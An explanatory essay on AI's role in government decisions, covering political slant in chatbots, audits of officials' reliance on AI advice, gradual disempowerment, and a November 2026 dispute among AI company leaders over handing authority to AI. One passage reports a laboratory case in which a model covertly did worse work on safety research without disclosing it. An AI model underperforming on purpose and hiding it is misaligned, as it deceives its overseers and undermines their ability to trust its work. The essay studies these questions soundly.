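| AI spreads slowly, under human control | Many trials, and people revise the drafts | Real tasks come years after the announcement, if at all | Leaders use AI to check and summarise | Agencies adapt with identity checks and sorting tools |
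| The titles are publicity | Politicians advertise that AI wrote the text | A launch, then no decisions | Leaders talk about using AI but can't name a decision it changed | Little, since senders rarely advertise that they used AI |

The cases of AIs holding office support publicity and slow adoption as explanations, because nobody has publicly traced a government decision to an AI with a title. When AI helped draft laws, politicians' own aims shaped most of what mattered, as Sanders and Schneier would expect, but nobody planned the 30-day deadline in Porto Alegre. The Emirati arrangement, with the same AI adviser at every level, is the closest to what Kulveit and colleagues fear, though outsiders don't know how often anyone overrules the adviser. The Californian email campaign fits the idea that AI helps people who already have money and contacts, but only if AI wrote the emails.

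Slow adoption doesn't show whether Kulveit and colleagues or Narayanan and Kapoor are right, because gradual disempowerment would also start slowly. As AI improves, Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push people out of the process, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect supervising AI to become a growing part of people's jobs.

Yearly figures on how often officials reject an AI's recommendations would be useful evidence. A falling rejection rate could mean that the AI had improved or that the officials had stopped reading them. An auditor could find out which by planting errors in the recommendations and counting how many the officials caught.

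### Whose aims does the AI carry out?

An AI can affect a decision by passing on the aims of the person who operates it. In their experiment, Fisher and colleagues used hidden instructions to give ChatGPT a political slant, and could reverse the slant by changing the instructions. The models that Potter and colleagues tested favoured Joe Biden without any such instructions, so they had acquired their slant in training.

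One way to tell these apart is to give the same model to people with different aims, and the same request to different models. For example, someone could send Rosário's 49-word prompt to ten models a hundred times each. If nearly every draft from one model had a 30-day deadline and drafts from the other models had different deadlines, the 30-day deadline would be a tendency of that model. If the deadline varied at random, it would be closer to an accident.

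An AI's tendency doesn't have to conflict with what the user wants. Rosário, for example, liked the deadline once he saw it. Narayanan and Kapoor call an AI misaligned if it acts against the intent of its developer or user, and filling a gap in a prompt doesn't go against that intent.

In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. This laboratory case is closer to a conflict, and it is evidence that a model's own tendencies can affect delegated work, though nobody has shown this happening in government.

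The distinction is harder to draw when the developer has political interests. A company could deliberately train a preference into its model, and a minister's office would then see the company's aim as a tendency of the model. This is one reason Elon Musk's presence mattered when Trump questioned Grok.

Gradual disempowerment doesn't require misaligned models. Kulveit and colleagues stress that institutions could drift away from people's interests even if each AI system did what its operator asked. If every ministry told its software to cut costs, and closing rural offices cut costs, villagers could lose their public services even though the software worked as instructed.

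### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies argued in public about whether people should deliberately hand decisions to AI. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published on 25 November, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than people. They argue, much as supporters of self-driving cars do, that once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to hand over control begins to look irrational or even unethical.

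Executives at rival companies had already objected to the idea, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". The Straits Times reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said earlier that month that curing cancer in exchange for "all agency and control" was "a terrible sales pitch".

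Mills also cited a February interview in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, favoured handing decisions to AI where lives or safety are at stake. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei has often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he objected that Axios had blurred the difference between an AI that governs society and one that completes a particular task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes his main argument at length. Defenders of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes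 better and faster decisions than democracy. Amodei thinks that even if they were right, people shouldn't give up self-government for efficiency, and he applies the same argument to government by AI.

Castro notes that this is close to Altman's stated position, so the companies may disagree less than the headlines suggested. Surveys find a similar preference among the public for AI that advises politicians over AI that replaces them. Amodei's remark about life-critical cases fits his distinction when a car is about to crash, but it fits less well when two patients need the only available liver, because that choice depends on what a society considers fair.

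Government work often combines tasks that can be delegated with the use of public power. The same software could compare 500 offers with a list of conditions, which is a task, and award the contract, which is a use of public power, in a few seconds. Rosário thought he was delegating a task when he asked ChatGPT to write up his ban, but the draft also included a rule on when residents could stop paying for water.
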